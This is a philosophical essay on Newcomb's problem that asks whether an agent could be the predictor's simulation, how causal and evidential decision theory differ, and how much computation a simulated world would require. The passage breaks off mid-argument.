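# Coarse-Grained Models of an Agent's Decisions, and Whether the Agent Could Be Located in One

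## Prediction, simulation and the question of which one you are

A coarse-grained model of an agent leaves out detail about the agent's surroundings, perceptions or thinking, and keeps what a forecaster needs to predict a choice. A shopkeeper who expects a regular customer to buy the same newspaper has such a model, and so does an insurer who sorts drivers by age. In decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, these models raise the question of whether the agent could be inside one. Suppose someone forecasts an agent's choice by running a model in which something sees and thinks what the agent does. The agent may then be unable to tell whether it is outside the model or inside it. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that this uncertainty changes what the agent should do. Their argument is easiest to follow when the model is a perfect copy, and much harder to assess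 when the model leaves out most of the detail.

The argument is based on Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose forecasts the agent has every reason to trust has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except which prediction was made.

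### Two ways to do the sum

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. To apply it, let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and let it be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent who one-boxes can expect R × $1,000,000. An agent who two-boxes gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million in the case where the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − R. One-boxing is therefore the better news when

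R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that with R at 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two sums, and it rises to 0.55 if the large sum is only ten times the small one. Neal adds that R has to be the agent's own probability that the predictor is right, given everything the agent knows about itself, and this may be lower than the predictor's success rate with other people.

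Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, and that the theory takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. By the time the agent chooses, the million is in the box or it isn't. Let p be the agent's probability that it is. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. R doesn't appear in the calculation. Philosophers say that two-boxing *dominates*. This result is awkward because, with a good predictor, agents who reason this way mostly get $1,000 and one-boxers mostly get a million.

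### A causal reason to take one box

The problem is usually stated without explaining how the predictor works, but the dominance argument relies on the agent choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent, in a simulated room with simulated boxes, and uses the simulation's choice as its forecast. There are then two choosers. The simulated one chooses before the predictor fills the real boxes, and its choice causes the predictor to put the million in or leave it out. If the simulation is good enough, neither chooser can tell which one it is. An agent who cares only about causal effects therefore has to allow for the chance that its own choice determines whether the million is in the box.

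Neal defends one-boxing on this ground, as does Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). The amounts below follow Neal's analysis and are what the real agent receives in each case.

| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the real agent takes one box | You are the simulation; the real agent takes both |
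|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better in the first two columns and worse in the last two. In the bottom row the other chooser's decision makes no difference, so the agent needs only one number: its credence (its degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that it is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, do the sum for a credence of 0.5. One-boxing comes out ahead by

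0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also favours one-boxing here, by $999,000 × R on Neal's figures. For a predictor who is almost always right, that is about twice the causal advantage, because an agent who follows EDT also treats its choice as evidence about what the other chooser does.

None of this involves backward causation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the order of events. The predictor scans the agent and runs the simulation, the simulation chooses, the predictor commits to a forecast, and then the real agent chooses. The real agent's choice therefore affects neither the simulation nor the forecast. In the comments, Neal compares the agent's ignorance of which one it is to that of someone who knows from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.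 This is an ordinary kind of ignorance, and it poses no problem for causal decision theorists.

A credence of 0.5 is far more than the argument needs. Call the credence c, call what one-boxing adds if the agent is the simulation the *gain*, and call what one-boxing forgoes if the agent is real the *cost*. An agent who follows CDT should one-box when

c × gain > (1 − c) × cost

which rearranges to c > cost / (gain + cost). With Newcomb's sums this is 1,000 / 1,001,000, so c only has to exceed 1/1001, a little under a tenth of one percent. Take an agent who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the predictor's model contains anyone at all, and who gives half of that to being the one inside. Its c is 0.005, and one-boxing still wins, with $5,000 on one side of the inequality and $995 on the other. The generosity comes from the stakes. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the agent would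 need a credence above one third. But for the standard amounts it hardly matters whether the right credence is a half or a twentieth, and a sceptic about one-boxing has to show that the agent can rule out being the model, or very nearly.

The calculation also depends on what the simulated agent wants. The simulation never gets any money, and the predictor will presumably shut it down soon after it has chosen. If it cares only about what happens to itself, its choice makes no difference to it, and the agent may as well decide as if it were real. Neal accepts that CDT would then recommend taking both boxes again. He thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care about the real agent, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the real agent. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute,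 and someone who cared only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future. The LessWrong post also assumes that the simulation cares about the real agent, and concedes that the argument may fail there.

Neal's reply is persuasive for human beings, who go on caring about themselves even as they change a good deal. It is less persuasive for an agent whose stipulated aim is to get money for itself, which is close to the aim in the textbook problem. An agent that wants the money to go to a charity avoids the difficulty, because it wants the same outcome whichever chooser it is.

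### Beliefs about one's own place

The credence c is a self-locating belief, meaning that it concerns who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world is like. An agent could know every fact about the set-up, including that there is one real agent and one simulation, and still not know which of them it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the standard examples. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he had not known that he himself was making it. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which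 god he is.

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* gives the best-known answer to how an agent should divide its credence among the places it might occupy. Dr. Evil, safe on the moon and about to destroy the Earth, receives a message from people who never mislead. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, where the duplicate is reading the same message, and they will torture the duplicate unless he acts as if to surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil, and that he ought to surrender if his plans aren't worth the risk. This reason applies even if Dr. Evil is thoroughly selfish, because if he is the duplicate, he will be the one tortured. The chooser in Newcomb's problem has no such stake, so the reasoning there depends heavily on the assumption about whose payoff matters.

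Elga states his rule in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and time, and it represents one exact predicament. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals' states feel just the same, including their apparent memories. Elga holds that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Because of the first condition, the rule does not require equal credence in the sceptic's hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat, which belongs to a different possible world. But a predictor's simulation runs in the agent's own world, and the agent knows about it.

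In Elga's argument for the equal split, researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and, however it lands, duplicate a man called Al overnight. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10 percent, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al. Elga's third premise, which he admits is the controversial one, is that it should also stay there if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Together these premises give each of the two heads predicaments 5 percent and each of the two tails predicaments 45 percent, so Al's credence that he is Al should be 50 percent. A critic who rejects the third premise can resist the exact half, but this hardly weakens the case for one-boxing, which needs a credence of only a thousandth.

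Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* raises a more serious objection, about evidence itself. On Timothy Williamson's view, roughly, a person's evidence depends on what she knows, and two people whose experiences feel the same may know different things. A woman with hands may know that she has them. If she does, her evidence rules out her being a handless simulation, and c falls to zero even for a perfect copy. Weatherson does not claim that this refutes Elga, who would reject Williamson's view. But it does mean that the causal case for one-boxing is available only to those who think that evidence, at least for this purpose, depends only on how things seem to the agent.

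### What a model can leave out

A predictor seldom needs a perfect copy, and its model can leave out three things. It can leave out the agent's *surroundings*, simulating a whole mind in a room but nothing outside the room. It can leave out the agent's *perceptions*, giving the decision process the information that there are two boxes, one of them transparent, without simulating how the agent sees them. Or it can leave out the *thinking*, as when a predictor looks up what people of the agent's type have chosen before and predicts the most common choice. A model may leave out all three and still predict very well.

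A coarse-grained model can have one of two properties without the other, though a perfect copy has both. *Shared evidence* means that something in the model has the same evidence as the agent. *Matching output* means that the model makes the same choice as the agent, whatever happens inside it. Cooper and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between exact copies, which have all the agent's observations, and decision-theoretic copies, which act as the agent does in all relevant situations. Their mathematical framework leaves observations out and so treats the two kinds of copy alike. They tentatively suggest that the agent should identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, reasoning that identification ought to depend only on an entity's behavioural or functional properties. The difference between behavioural and functional properties matters here, because two systems can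 behave alike, at least over a single choice, while their inner workings have nothing in common.

Self-locating belief normally goes with shared evidence, because being unsure which of two things one is means lacking evidence that rules one of them out. Agreement in behaviour doesn't remove such evidence. Someone who learns that a certain weathervane has always pointed left when she turned left has found a remarkable predictor, but she has no reason to wonder whether she is the weathervane. Uncertainty about who one is doesn't require agreement in behaviour either. Lewis's gods do quite different things and still cannot tell which of them they are. Shared evidence also requires that both things have evidence. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of, and infers that a detailed simulation would be conscious. He notes that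 a reader who thinks the simulation would be a "zombie", with no experience, can be certain of not being it.

The distinction between prediction and simulation makes little difference for EDT, because matching the agent's output is enough to push the predictor's reliability R above 0.5005. The causal argument needs the agent's credence c that it is in the model to be above 1/1001, and a model that only matches its output gives the agent no obvious reason to raise c above zero.

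An agent who cannot rule out being a perfect copy may still be able to rule out being a coarse-grained model, even if a chain of unnoticeable omissions connects the two. Weatherson imagines a thousand copies of one woman in a thousand cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. No one could tell any cell from its neighbour, yet the woman in the green cell can see that she is not in the red one, so two cells can be distinguishable even when a chain of indistinguishable neighbours connects them. We therefore have to ask whether each kind of model contains anything that the agent, given the evidence it has, cannot rule out being. If it doesn't, we have to ask whether an agent who counts only causal effects has any other reason to leave the $1,000.

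## Whether a reliable predictor has to copy the whole mind

In the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the predictor is reliable but knows nothing about its methods. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, that reliability alone shows that the predictor has run a full copy of the agent's mind. If he is right, the agent doesn't have to ask what the predictor's model leaves out.

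Aaronson starts from the variety of things a choice can depend on. He imagines someone standing in front of the boxes, irritated with the predictor, whose presumption reminds them of a patronising counsellor at a summer camp and a quarrel about hidden candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd and one-boxing would be an odd thing to do. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know about the camp, the counsellor and the mood that brought them to mind. The chooser could have used any other memory in the same way. Aaronson concludes that predicting the choice is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about you.

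The term comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A problem is complete for a class if a solution to it would also solve every other problem in the class. The idea would carry over to prediction roughly as follows. Suppose a predictor can foresee what an agent would do under any rule the agent might adopt. Someone who wants to know whether the name of the agent's childhood friend has an odd number of letters could use the predictor to find out what the agent would do after resolving to take one box if the number is odd and two if it is even. The prediction would reveal the answer. The same method works for any fact the agent can consult, so a predictor that can handle every such rule has all the information the agent could bring to the decision, although the agent follows only one rule when it actually decides.

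### What the definition adds

Aaronson relies on a definition to get from what the predictor has to know to the existence of a second chooser: "“You” are anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." He grants that this seems circular. It implies that any outside entity able to predict you as well as you could predict yourself is running another copy of you. He compares this with arithmetic, where a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

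When a commenter called Wolfgang objected that the argument assumes prediction requires complete emulation, Aaronson answered that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. This answers the objection only for people who accept the definition, which treats matching all of someone's behaviour as enough to make the model that person and doesn't mention shared evidence. Anything that gives the right products multiplies, because multiplication is only a relation between inputs and outputs, but whether a person is like that is disputed. A reader who rejects the definition can accept everything about the letters and still deny that there is a thinker inside the predictor.

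The definition isn't enough for the argument, because it refers to behaviour in general and the predictor only has to foresee one choice. The letters are needed to get from that choice to the rest of the agent's behaviour. When Aaronson restated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he replaced the camp with a childhood friend's name and did not repeat the definition. He wrote more cautiously that it seemed to him a reliable predictor must possess a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the agent.

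### How much of a mind one choice depends on

Wolfgang also pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which box the person will pick, not their inner feelings, and perhaps only a small part of the brain matters for that. Aaronson replied that you could choose to base the decision on whatever feelings or childhood memories you cared about. Another commenter, "cheshire cat", doubted this, because people have limited capacity for computation and can't base a choice on just any aspect of their experience. For example, someone who has forgotten a friend's name can't decide by counting its letters, so a predictor can safely leave the name out.

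Aaronson's reply to cheshire cat makes a weaker claim than the original post. He wrote that the predictor must be just powerful enough to predict how many boxes you will open and any other aspect of you or your environment "to which that choice might be sensitive". Apart from the environment, this is the *decision-relevant process*, meaning the parts of an agent's perception or thinking that would change its choice if they were different. A model of this process can omit everything else. Cheshire cat agreed, and suggested that the predictor might know what you will have for dinner without knowing whether you will end up with an odd or even number of research papers.

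How far this reply weakens the original claim depends on what "might" covers. If it covers anything the agent could conceivably decide to consult, the predictor has to model all of it and the original claim stands. If it covers only what would sway the agent as it actually deliberates, the model may be quite small. A predictor needs only the smaller model, since it has to be right about the choice the agent makes, not the choices it would have made under other rules. But it has to find out which memory will sway the agent, and for someone as distractible as the man with the candy bars, that may mean following the whole train of thought. A partial model is therefore enough, but how partial it can be for a particular person remains unsettled.

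Aaronson still held that the predictor must create another instance of you, at least at the moment of choice, and that whenever you think about something relevant to the boxes, you should be unsure whether the thoughts are yours or the predictor's. A reliable predictor can omit a detail that would tell the agent apart from the model only if the agent won't act on it. Suppose the model leaves out an itch in the agent's foot because the itch makes no difference to the choice. An agent who notices the itch seems to have evidence that it is outside the model. But if the agent then reasons that it must be real and should take both boxes, the itch has affected the choice, and a reliable predictor would have had to include it. The post makes a similar point about people who pinch themselves to prove they are real, since their simulated doubles do the same. This argument supports Aaronson's position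 when the model works by thinking the agent's thoughts, but not when the predictor gets its answer in some other way.

Wolfgang's last objection describes another way to predict a person's choice without copying her whole mind. If Aaronson's argument becomes famous, the predictor only has to check whether a person knows and accepts it, and will predict one-boxing for everyone who does. Wolfgang concluded that these people should now take both boxes. Aaronson replied with a joke about how the predictor can never rest on its laurels, but the objection is serious. A person firmly persuaded by the argument is easy to predict, so the predictor has no reason to run a copy of her, and without a copy the argument gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. If she notices this and changes her mind, the predictor will also need to ask whether she has thought of Wolfgang's point, but that is still far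 less than simulating her mind.

Chance doesn't force the predictor to make a copy either. Suppose an agent takes one box with probability p, perhaps by tossing a weighted coin, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The post gives the agent's expected payoff as

1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1. The predictor can offer this bargain if it knows p, whatever else it doesn't know about the agent.

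### Reading a program without running it

A predictor can sometimes skip most of an agent's computation. Suppose the agent is a program with one loop inside another. The loops update a running value nearly a million times by adding, subtracting and taking remainders, but the last line returns 42 whatever that value is. A programmer who checks that the loops end and that nothing inside them can stop the program early will know the output for certain without doing any of the arithmetic. If the last line returned "take one box" instead, she could predict the agent's choice perfectly in the same way. She would arguably have simulated the only part that matters, but that part is a single instruction, which has no evidence about anything.

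Her method depends on how this program is written, and nobody has a method that works for all programs. Aaronson defended his view by analogy with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. He noted that anyone who could solve it could also predict whether a machine will ever enter a particular state. But the halting problem is unsolvable only when one method must work for every program. Aaronson himself observes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that it is easy to decide whether most programs that arise in practice will halt.

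He makes a related point there about computing power. For an input of length n, a single program can simulate any program that takes n² steps, and it needs about n^2.0001 steps to do so. The time hierarchy theorem rules out simulating all such programs in significantly fewer than n² steps. A predictor that must be ready for any agent of a given computing power therefore needs about as much power as the agent, though it may need far less if it has to predict only one particular agent.

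The claim that Newcomb's problem is you-complete has a problem, because completeness is a property of large families of questions, and "Will this agent take one box?" is a single question with two possible answers. A slip of paper with "one" written on it may be correct. The difficulty is in having grounds to trust it, which is harder for some agents than for others.

People are more predictable than they expect, even though nobody can read a decision from a brain as they could from the last line of a short program. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes a program Aaronson had written years earlier that asked users to press the G or H key in any order. It guessed each key from what had usually followed the same short run of keys before, and it was right about 70 percent of the time. If a Newcomb predictor were equally accurate, EDT would value one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing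 at $301,000. A predictor can thus be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree without containing anything like a mind, although the key-press program had a long record of each user's choices and the usual Newcomb predictor does not. Aaronson thinks everyone should concede this much predictability, but his argument is about a predictor that is hardly ever wrong.

### Near-perfect accuracy and simple habits

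Neal came to the simulation argument independently and wrote a paper on it in about 1986, which *Mind* rejected. He gets the second chooser from functionalism rather than from Aaronson's definition, so he has to show that the predictor simulates the person's thoughts in detail. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) accepted that some actions are easy to predict, but argued that others can be predicted only by a predictor who knows almost every detail of a person's memories and inclinations and uses them to simulate what the person will do. Because the choice between one box and two must be hard to predict for at least some people, he held that anyone who thinks accurate prediction is possible without simulation or backward causation should at least hint at how.

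In August 2026, Neal made the claim more definite. A predictor who sorts people into groups can improve by using more attributes. But once the attributes include the strengths of individual synapses, each person is unlike anyone the predictor has data on, and statistical patterns no longer help. Reaching an accuracy R of, say, 0.9999 seems to require simulating the person's thoughts in detail, along with their surroundings, because the choice might depend on whether some memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation.

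Consider how this applies to people with simple habits. Imagine a town where everyone decides such matters by a maxim learned in childhood, half of them by "never leave money on the table" and half by "don't be greedy". A predictor who asks each person which maxim they learned will always be right and never simulates anyone. Now suppose that only a share h of the population is like this, and that the predictor's accuracy for everyone else is r. Then

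R = h + (1 − h) × r

If r is 0.9, R reaches 0.9999 only when h is 0.999. If half the population deliberates afresh, R is 0.95. Neal's claim is therefore plausible for a mixed population but false for one whose members act from habit.

Neal could reply that the town doesn't meet his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. One condition is that the participants include people who are inclined to think carefully. Adding one ditherer for every 9,999 townspeople would satisfy this and keep R at 0.9999 or above, even if the predictor always got the ditherer wrong. But Neal also requires that nothing participants know about themselves change their probability that the predictor is right. The ditherer fails this condition because she knows that she dithers. Townspeople who know their own habits fail it too. A man who is sure that the predictor has read his maxim already knows what is in the opaque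 box, and if he broke his habit, he would expect the prediction to be wrong.

A harder case for Neal is a woman who deliberates with an open mind but always takes both boxes, whichever memories surface and whether or not the pencil breaks. Her choice is easy to predict even though her thoughts are not. If everyone were like her, some always taking one box and others always taking both, without knowing this about themselves, a predictor could be nearly perfect by finding out one fact about each person. Neal's conditions would all still hold. His claim therefore depends on enough careful thinkers wavering, which is probably true of human beings but doesn't follow from the idea of accurate prediction.

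People who waver are also hard to simulate accurately. Quantum physics doesn't allow perfect copying, and whether thought depends only on coarser features of the brain is an open empirical question. Neal thinks it likely that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the participant. But he expects this being would often choose differently from some participants, because their decisions depend on fine details of memory or on the exact timing of a reaction. Simulation would be least accurate for these participants, even though they are the ones for whom the predictor most needs it. If there are many of them, perhaps no method can predict human choices with 0.9999 accuracy. Neal notes that the difficulty disappears for an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer, since the predictor can copy its state exactly and run the copy in the same artificial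 environment.

A predictor that has all the information in a mind might not have to run that mind. *Outside the Box*, an article from FQXi, which funds research on the foundations of physics, describes a proposal to use counterfactual quantum computation, which infers a computation's result without performing the computation. The method derives from a thought experiment in which someone checks whether a bomb works without setting it off. In Newcomb's problem, a computer might use this method to learn what the simulated agent would choose without making a conscious copy. The computer would still need the complete simulation, ready to run. Doing this is as far beyond present technology as Neal's brain measurements, but the proposal is the kind of hint he asked for in 2006.

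An agent who knows only the predictor's record is unlikely to know that its accuracy is as high as 0.9999. In the 2005 post the predictor has been right in hundreds of games, and a commenter named Paul remarked that this is no evidence for an accuracy above 99.9 percent. After 300 successes and no failures, an error rate of 1 percent is still just compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes without a failure. But the causal case for one-boxing doesn't require proof that the predictor must have simulated the agent, because a credence of one in a thousand in being the simulation is enough. The case fails if the agent learns that the predictor only asked about the agent's maxims.

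## A whole mind in a world that contains only what it observes

If the predictor does simulate the whole mind, it still has to give that mind surroundings, but a mind in a room observes very little of the universe. The predictor can save computation by filling in each part of the surroundings only when the agent looks at it. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only the parts of a scene the player can see. If this works, the simulated agent sees, remembers and thinks what the real one does, even though most of its world is never filled in.

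### Worlds with edges

The best-known argument that a world containing only what the mind observes would be enough comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He asked whether an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors in large numbers. He thought that simulating the universe down to the quantum level was hopeless, but that the simulators would only have to make sure that the simulated people, behaving in normal ways, don't notice any irregularities. They can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and they can store distant stars in a highly compressed form that includes only what people can observe from Earth. They can fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody is about to look through one.

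Bostrom made an exception for machines that use unobserved microscopic processes to produce results people can check. The main example is a computer, which the simulators would have to simulate down to its logic elements. If somebody noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) responds to an early draft of Bostrom's paper. Engineers who simulate a vibrating aeroplane wing compute it in finer detail where it bends more. The right amount of detail for any place depends on how much computation the detail takes and how much an error there would affect the results that matter. Far from the people they care about, simulators might therefore generate behaviour at random from the statistics of earlier simulations, or replay stored records. Some members of a crowd might be simple programs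 that wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly did. A LessWrong post, *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?*, credits Hanson with the view that everything outside the solar system would run like the display in a planetarium. This goes beyond the wording of his paper, but his rule about computation and error leads to the same view.

Hanson's main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation may last a single night and contain only the building and a few people visible from it. A simulated partygoer who saves for retirement will never retire, and one who worries about the poor in Ethiopia is worrying about people who do not exist. Hanson concludes that people who might live in such a world should, other things being equal, care less about others and live more for today.

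His conclusion doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. He notes that a simulated person can affect the real world only by influencing whoever is observing the simulation, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor is observing and will act on what it sees. So an agent who wants the money to go to a hospital in Ethiopia still has a reason to take one box, even if its own world contains nothing outside the room.

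A world with edges does raise another doubt, which Neal mentions in a footnote and sets aside. If the predictor can simulate an agent's thoughts, perhaps the whole set-up is fictional, with no real participant and no money. Let q be the probability that a real payout exists, given that the agent is the simulation. An agent with credence c in being the simulation should then take one box when

c × q × gain > (1 − c) × cost

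With c at one half and the usual sums, q only has to exceed one in a thousand.

### Furnishing the room

Neal's participants deliberate in a closed room with pencil and paper. He requires the predictor to know everything in that room and in the room where it examined them, and both rooms to be isolated from the outside world. Bostrom's simulators only have to keep the agent from noticing anything wrong, so if the room had a window, they could invent a passer-by. A predictor can't safely do this, because the passer-by's red coat might remind the agent of an old quarrel and change its decision. The predictor has to match reality in every detail that could sway the agent, as well as avoid irregularities.

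The opaque box is the easiest thing to simulate. Nobody looks inside before choosing, and the simulation can end with the choice, so the simulated box needs no contents. It can't have the right contents anyway, since these depend on a forecast the predictor hasn't made yet. This would be a problem only if the agent could lift the box. A million dollars in hundred-dollar notes weighs about ten kilograms, so the predictor would have to choose a weight for the simulated box before making its forecast. The real agent would learn from the weight what was inside.

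If the agent does a sum on paper, the predictor has to keep the marks there for when the agent looks back at them. The simulated mind does the arithmetic itself. If the agent uses a pocket calculator, the predictor has to supply correct answers, which is Bostrom's exception on a small scale.

A coin is harder, and Neal notes that the predictor may have to simulate its flight accurately. A simulated coin that landed at random would look perfectly normal and still ruin the forecast. If the agent takes one box with probability p, and the simulated coin is independent of the real one, the forecast is right with probability

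p² + (1 − p)²

For a fair coin this is one half. An agent can also randomise in its head, for instance by taking one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. This is easier to predict, because a simulation that includes the agent's memory of the number will get the same sum.

Neal works out what happens if the predictor runs three simulations with independent randomising and forecasts whatever the majority does. If everyone takes one box with probability p, the majority does so with probability m = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real agent can expect

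1,000,000 × m + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983, at eight cents more than a million dollars. The real and simulated choosers therefore do slightly better if they can differ, which refutes the idea that they are one person who must always choose alike.

### The friend behind the boxes

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whether or not the friend sees a million dollars, he would want you to take both boxes. He isn't allowed to tell you, but you know what he would advise, so you should do it. In his 2006 paper, Neal replied that the friend may not be there. If you are the simulation and the predictor didn't simulate your friend, nobody is looking into the boxes. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take only one.

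The first half of this reply is right. In the simulation, the opaque box has no contents yet for your friend to see. You know only that he would advise two-boxing if you are real, and you already knew that two-boxing is better in that case. Imagining his advice doesn't change your credence that you are the simulation.

The second half requires the friend to be as uncertain as you are. If he might also be simulated, he can't rely on what he sees in the box, because the predictor may have invented it. But if he knew he was in the real room, he would still tell you to take both, and he would be right.

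To simulate an imagined friend, the predictor only has to simulate your thoughts about him. If he can answer questions, the predictor also has to work out his replies, which may require simulating a second mind. Hanson's mumbling extras would be enough only for people too far away to talk with you.

### What a partial world costs

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated whether anyone could simulate a world like ours. He multiplies the most information that physics allows a region to hold by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, assuming the computer is as cold as the cosmic background radiation, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The amounts below are Vazza's figures for the energy needed to encode each simulation's data, before anyone runs it. Ten million ergs make one joule.

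| | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy (ergs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole visible universe | 1.64 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.64 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.24 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The first case would need more energy than the observable universe contains. The second would need roughly the energy it takes to pull the Milky Way apart, and about as much again at every time step.

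For the third case, Vazza asks how coarse a simulated Earth could be without our instruments detecting it. The Large Hadron Collider probes very small distances, but only around a 27-kilometre ring, and cosmic rays test only the atmosphere. Neither would reveal a coarse interior, but the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects neutrinos that have passed through the whole Earth. Vazza infers that the simulation must resolve the entire interior to a scale over a hundred million times smaller than a proton. Storing that much information would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which he thinks an advanced civilisation might manage, but the simulation would run too slowly. The blog post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* summarises his result by saying that one second of the Earth's history would take geological epochs to simulate on a black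 hole, the most powerful computer conceivable.

That post argues that Vazza has missed Bostrom's premise, and it announces a commentary by Edge and Brown (2026) in the same journal as his article. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a simulation driven by events and dependent on observers, which would need far less computing than one that runs everything continuously. Vazza wrote on Mastodon, "I stand by my take", and joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other that they miss the point (franco_vazza, 2026).

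The critics are right about the neutrinos. IceCube records flashes of light in ice, so Bostrom's simulators would have to supply convincing flashes, not the neutrino's whole path through the rock. Vazza's method of scaling down is also doubtful. He makes the number of bits inversely proportional to the square of the smallest detail's size. For an Earth with millimetre detail, this gives about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits, or one bit for every 2,000 square metres of the surface, which is plainly too few. His figures show that simulating everything is infeasible, but they are a poor guide to the resources needed for a world filled in on demand.

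Vazza assumes that the simulators live under our laws of physics. Someone who thinks our universe is a simulation can reply that the simulators' universe may have different laws, but the assumption fits Newcomb's problem, where the predictor lives in the agent's own universe. Vazza also takes a planet to be the smallest system that would reproduce human experience, whereas the predictor needs to simulate only a room. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and that the senses have a capacity of about 10⁸ bits per second. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, an hour's deliberation takes 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers today, would complete them in six minutes.

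The senses would deliver at most 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits in that hour, so most of the computation would go into simulating the mind rather than its surroundings. But Bostrom's figures are useful only to someone who knows which operations to perform, and we can't yet make the brain measurements needed to find out. The predictor also has to finish before the real agent starts to deliberate. If it can't run the simulation faster than real time, Neal suggests slowing the participant down in a strong gravitational field.

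### Looking behind things

The case for treating a partial world as good enough assumes that an agent's evidence is how things seem to it, including its apparent memories. The predictor can then leave out anything that the agent has never observed and that has affected nothing it has observed, because leaving it out doesn't change how things seem to the agent. The real agent and its copy in a one-room world therefore have the same evidence, and neither can rule out being the other. Elga's rule for dividing credence supports the same conclusion, because it depends on how the two individuals feel, not on what surrounds them.

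But an agent can go and look. Suppose the real world passes every check the agent makes, and the simulated world passes each one with probability s, independently of the others. An agent that began with a credence of one half, and has seen n checks pass, should now have

c = sⁿ / (1 + sⁿ)

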